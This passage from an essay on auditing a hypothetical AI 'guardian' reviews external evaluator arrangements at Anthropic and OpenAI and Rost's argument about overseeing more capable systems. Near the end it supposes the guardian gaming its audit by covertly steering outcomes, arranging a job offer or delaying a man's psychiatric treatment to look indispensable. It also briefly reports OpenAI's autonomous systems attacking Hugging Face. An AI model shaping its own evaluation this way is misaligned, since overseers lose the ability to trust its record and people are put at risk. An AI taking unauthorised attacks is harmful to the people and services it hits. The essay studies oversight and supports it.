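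That doubt makes a report of low risk much less reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only about 61% confident that the risk is low after reading such a report. Auditors should likewise ask how often their audit would approve a bad guardian.

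Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Still, the internal report contained examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Auditors who read only an operator's published summaries could likewise overrate a guardian.

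In an earlier review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident. Such a short record is good evidence against frequent misbehaviour but weak evidence against a rare catastrophe.

Anthropic announced broader terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it can no longer veto the reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

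In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal this, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A guardian's auditors would need the same right to disclose redactions, since the operator could justify redacting almost any case file by saying it would be useful to plotters.

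Gyges (2026) criticizes METR's independence more harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and computing. The October terms dealt with the veto, but Anthropic offered the access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it. A guardian's auditors would therefore need a legal right of access.

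OpenAI grants less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

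Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the pilot's staff, decides on any further access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

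Talking to employees is also difficult. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

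Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He quotes a rule that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a guardian's auditors worked under this rule and an officer told them that his colleagues secretly visit the people selected for no intervention, they could publish this only with the operator's confirmation or their own proof. They could still say that the operator had refused to confirm something.

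These arrangements would still let a guardian's auditors run the model on files of their own choosing, read its reasoning and examine its monitoring records. METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to following up untreated cases. METR will search the company's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, so it can examine cases that raised no alarm as well as those that did.

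But the evaluators study what models do inside a company, while the outcomes of a guardian's interventions are recorded elsewhere, in court files and hospital records. Neither company's terms let evaluators withhold an intervention at random. A six-week pilot would end before any 90-day forecast reached its deadline, and a four-month pilot would yield results only for alerts from roughly the first month. The programme at OpenAI focuses on models during training and internal use, so it doesn't cover referrals of users to the police, which are the part of OpenAI's work most like a guardian's.

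Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For a guardian, those procedures include what the police do after receiving a request, so auditors would need access to the police as well as the developer.

### Can people audit a system more capable than they are?

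Complete access is of limited use to auditors who can't understand what they see. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of accountability assume that those who govern and those who oversee them have roughly similar cognitive abilities. He considers a system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited field such as monitoring risks to human survival.

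Rost divides accountability into three parts: transparency (overseers can see what an institution does and why), answerability (they can make it justify its decisions) and sanctionability (they can impose consequences). In a central bank, one part can be weak while the others still work. The bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators with economists on their staff can check whether inflation met the target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Rost thinks all three parts weaken together when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because each part depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

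One reply is that people can count outcomes without understanding the forecaster. A beginner who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still count its wins. Likewise, a clerk with a list of forecasts and access to court records could discover that 1% of untreated alerts ended in harm, not 10%. Rost partly agrees. He allows that an authority might earn trust through its track record if people can compare the results with a credible counterfactual, which he thinks may be feasible where the gap in ability is moderate.

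The reply is strongest when auditors withhold interventions at random, because even a clever guardian can't make fifty withheld alerts unrepresentative unless it can predict or influence which alerts are chosen. This answers Rost well for common threats of moderate severity.

But even auditors as intelligent as the guardian couldn't observe what would have happened if it hadn't acted, so Rost's gap in ability doesn't cause that problem. The gap matters when auditors have no outcomes to count and must judge the guardian's reasoning instead. Suppose the guardian orders a raid because a pattern in 40,000 laboratory purchases suggests that someone is preparing an epidemic. If no biologist can follow the inference, an inquiry board can't say whether the raid was justified.

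Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access. His example of the first is COMPAS, a simple statistical model that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer kept the workings secret. Most of the obstacles in the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements also come from secrecy, and better terms could remove them. But auditors may soon face the second kind too. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain what to make of it.

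Counting also fails if the guardian can influence the outcomes it is scored on. Rost warns that a superior system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Suppose the lottery selects a man for the guardian to leave alone. The guardian sends no police but arranges for a recruiter to offer him a job in another city. He never attacks anyone, and the auditors wrongly conclude that he was harmless. To look indispensable, the guardian could instead delay his application for psychiatric treatment and make an attack more likely.

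Auditors with complete logs would see the job offer or the delay, but they would still have to recognise it as an intervention. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess its outcomes. A guardian's designers could also limit it to a short list of actions, such as warning someone, blocking a purchase or calling the police. Auditors could then treat any other action in the log as a violation without working out what it was for.
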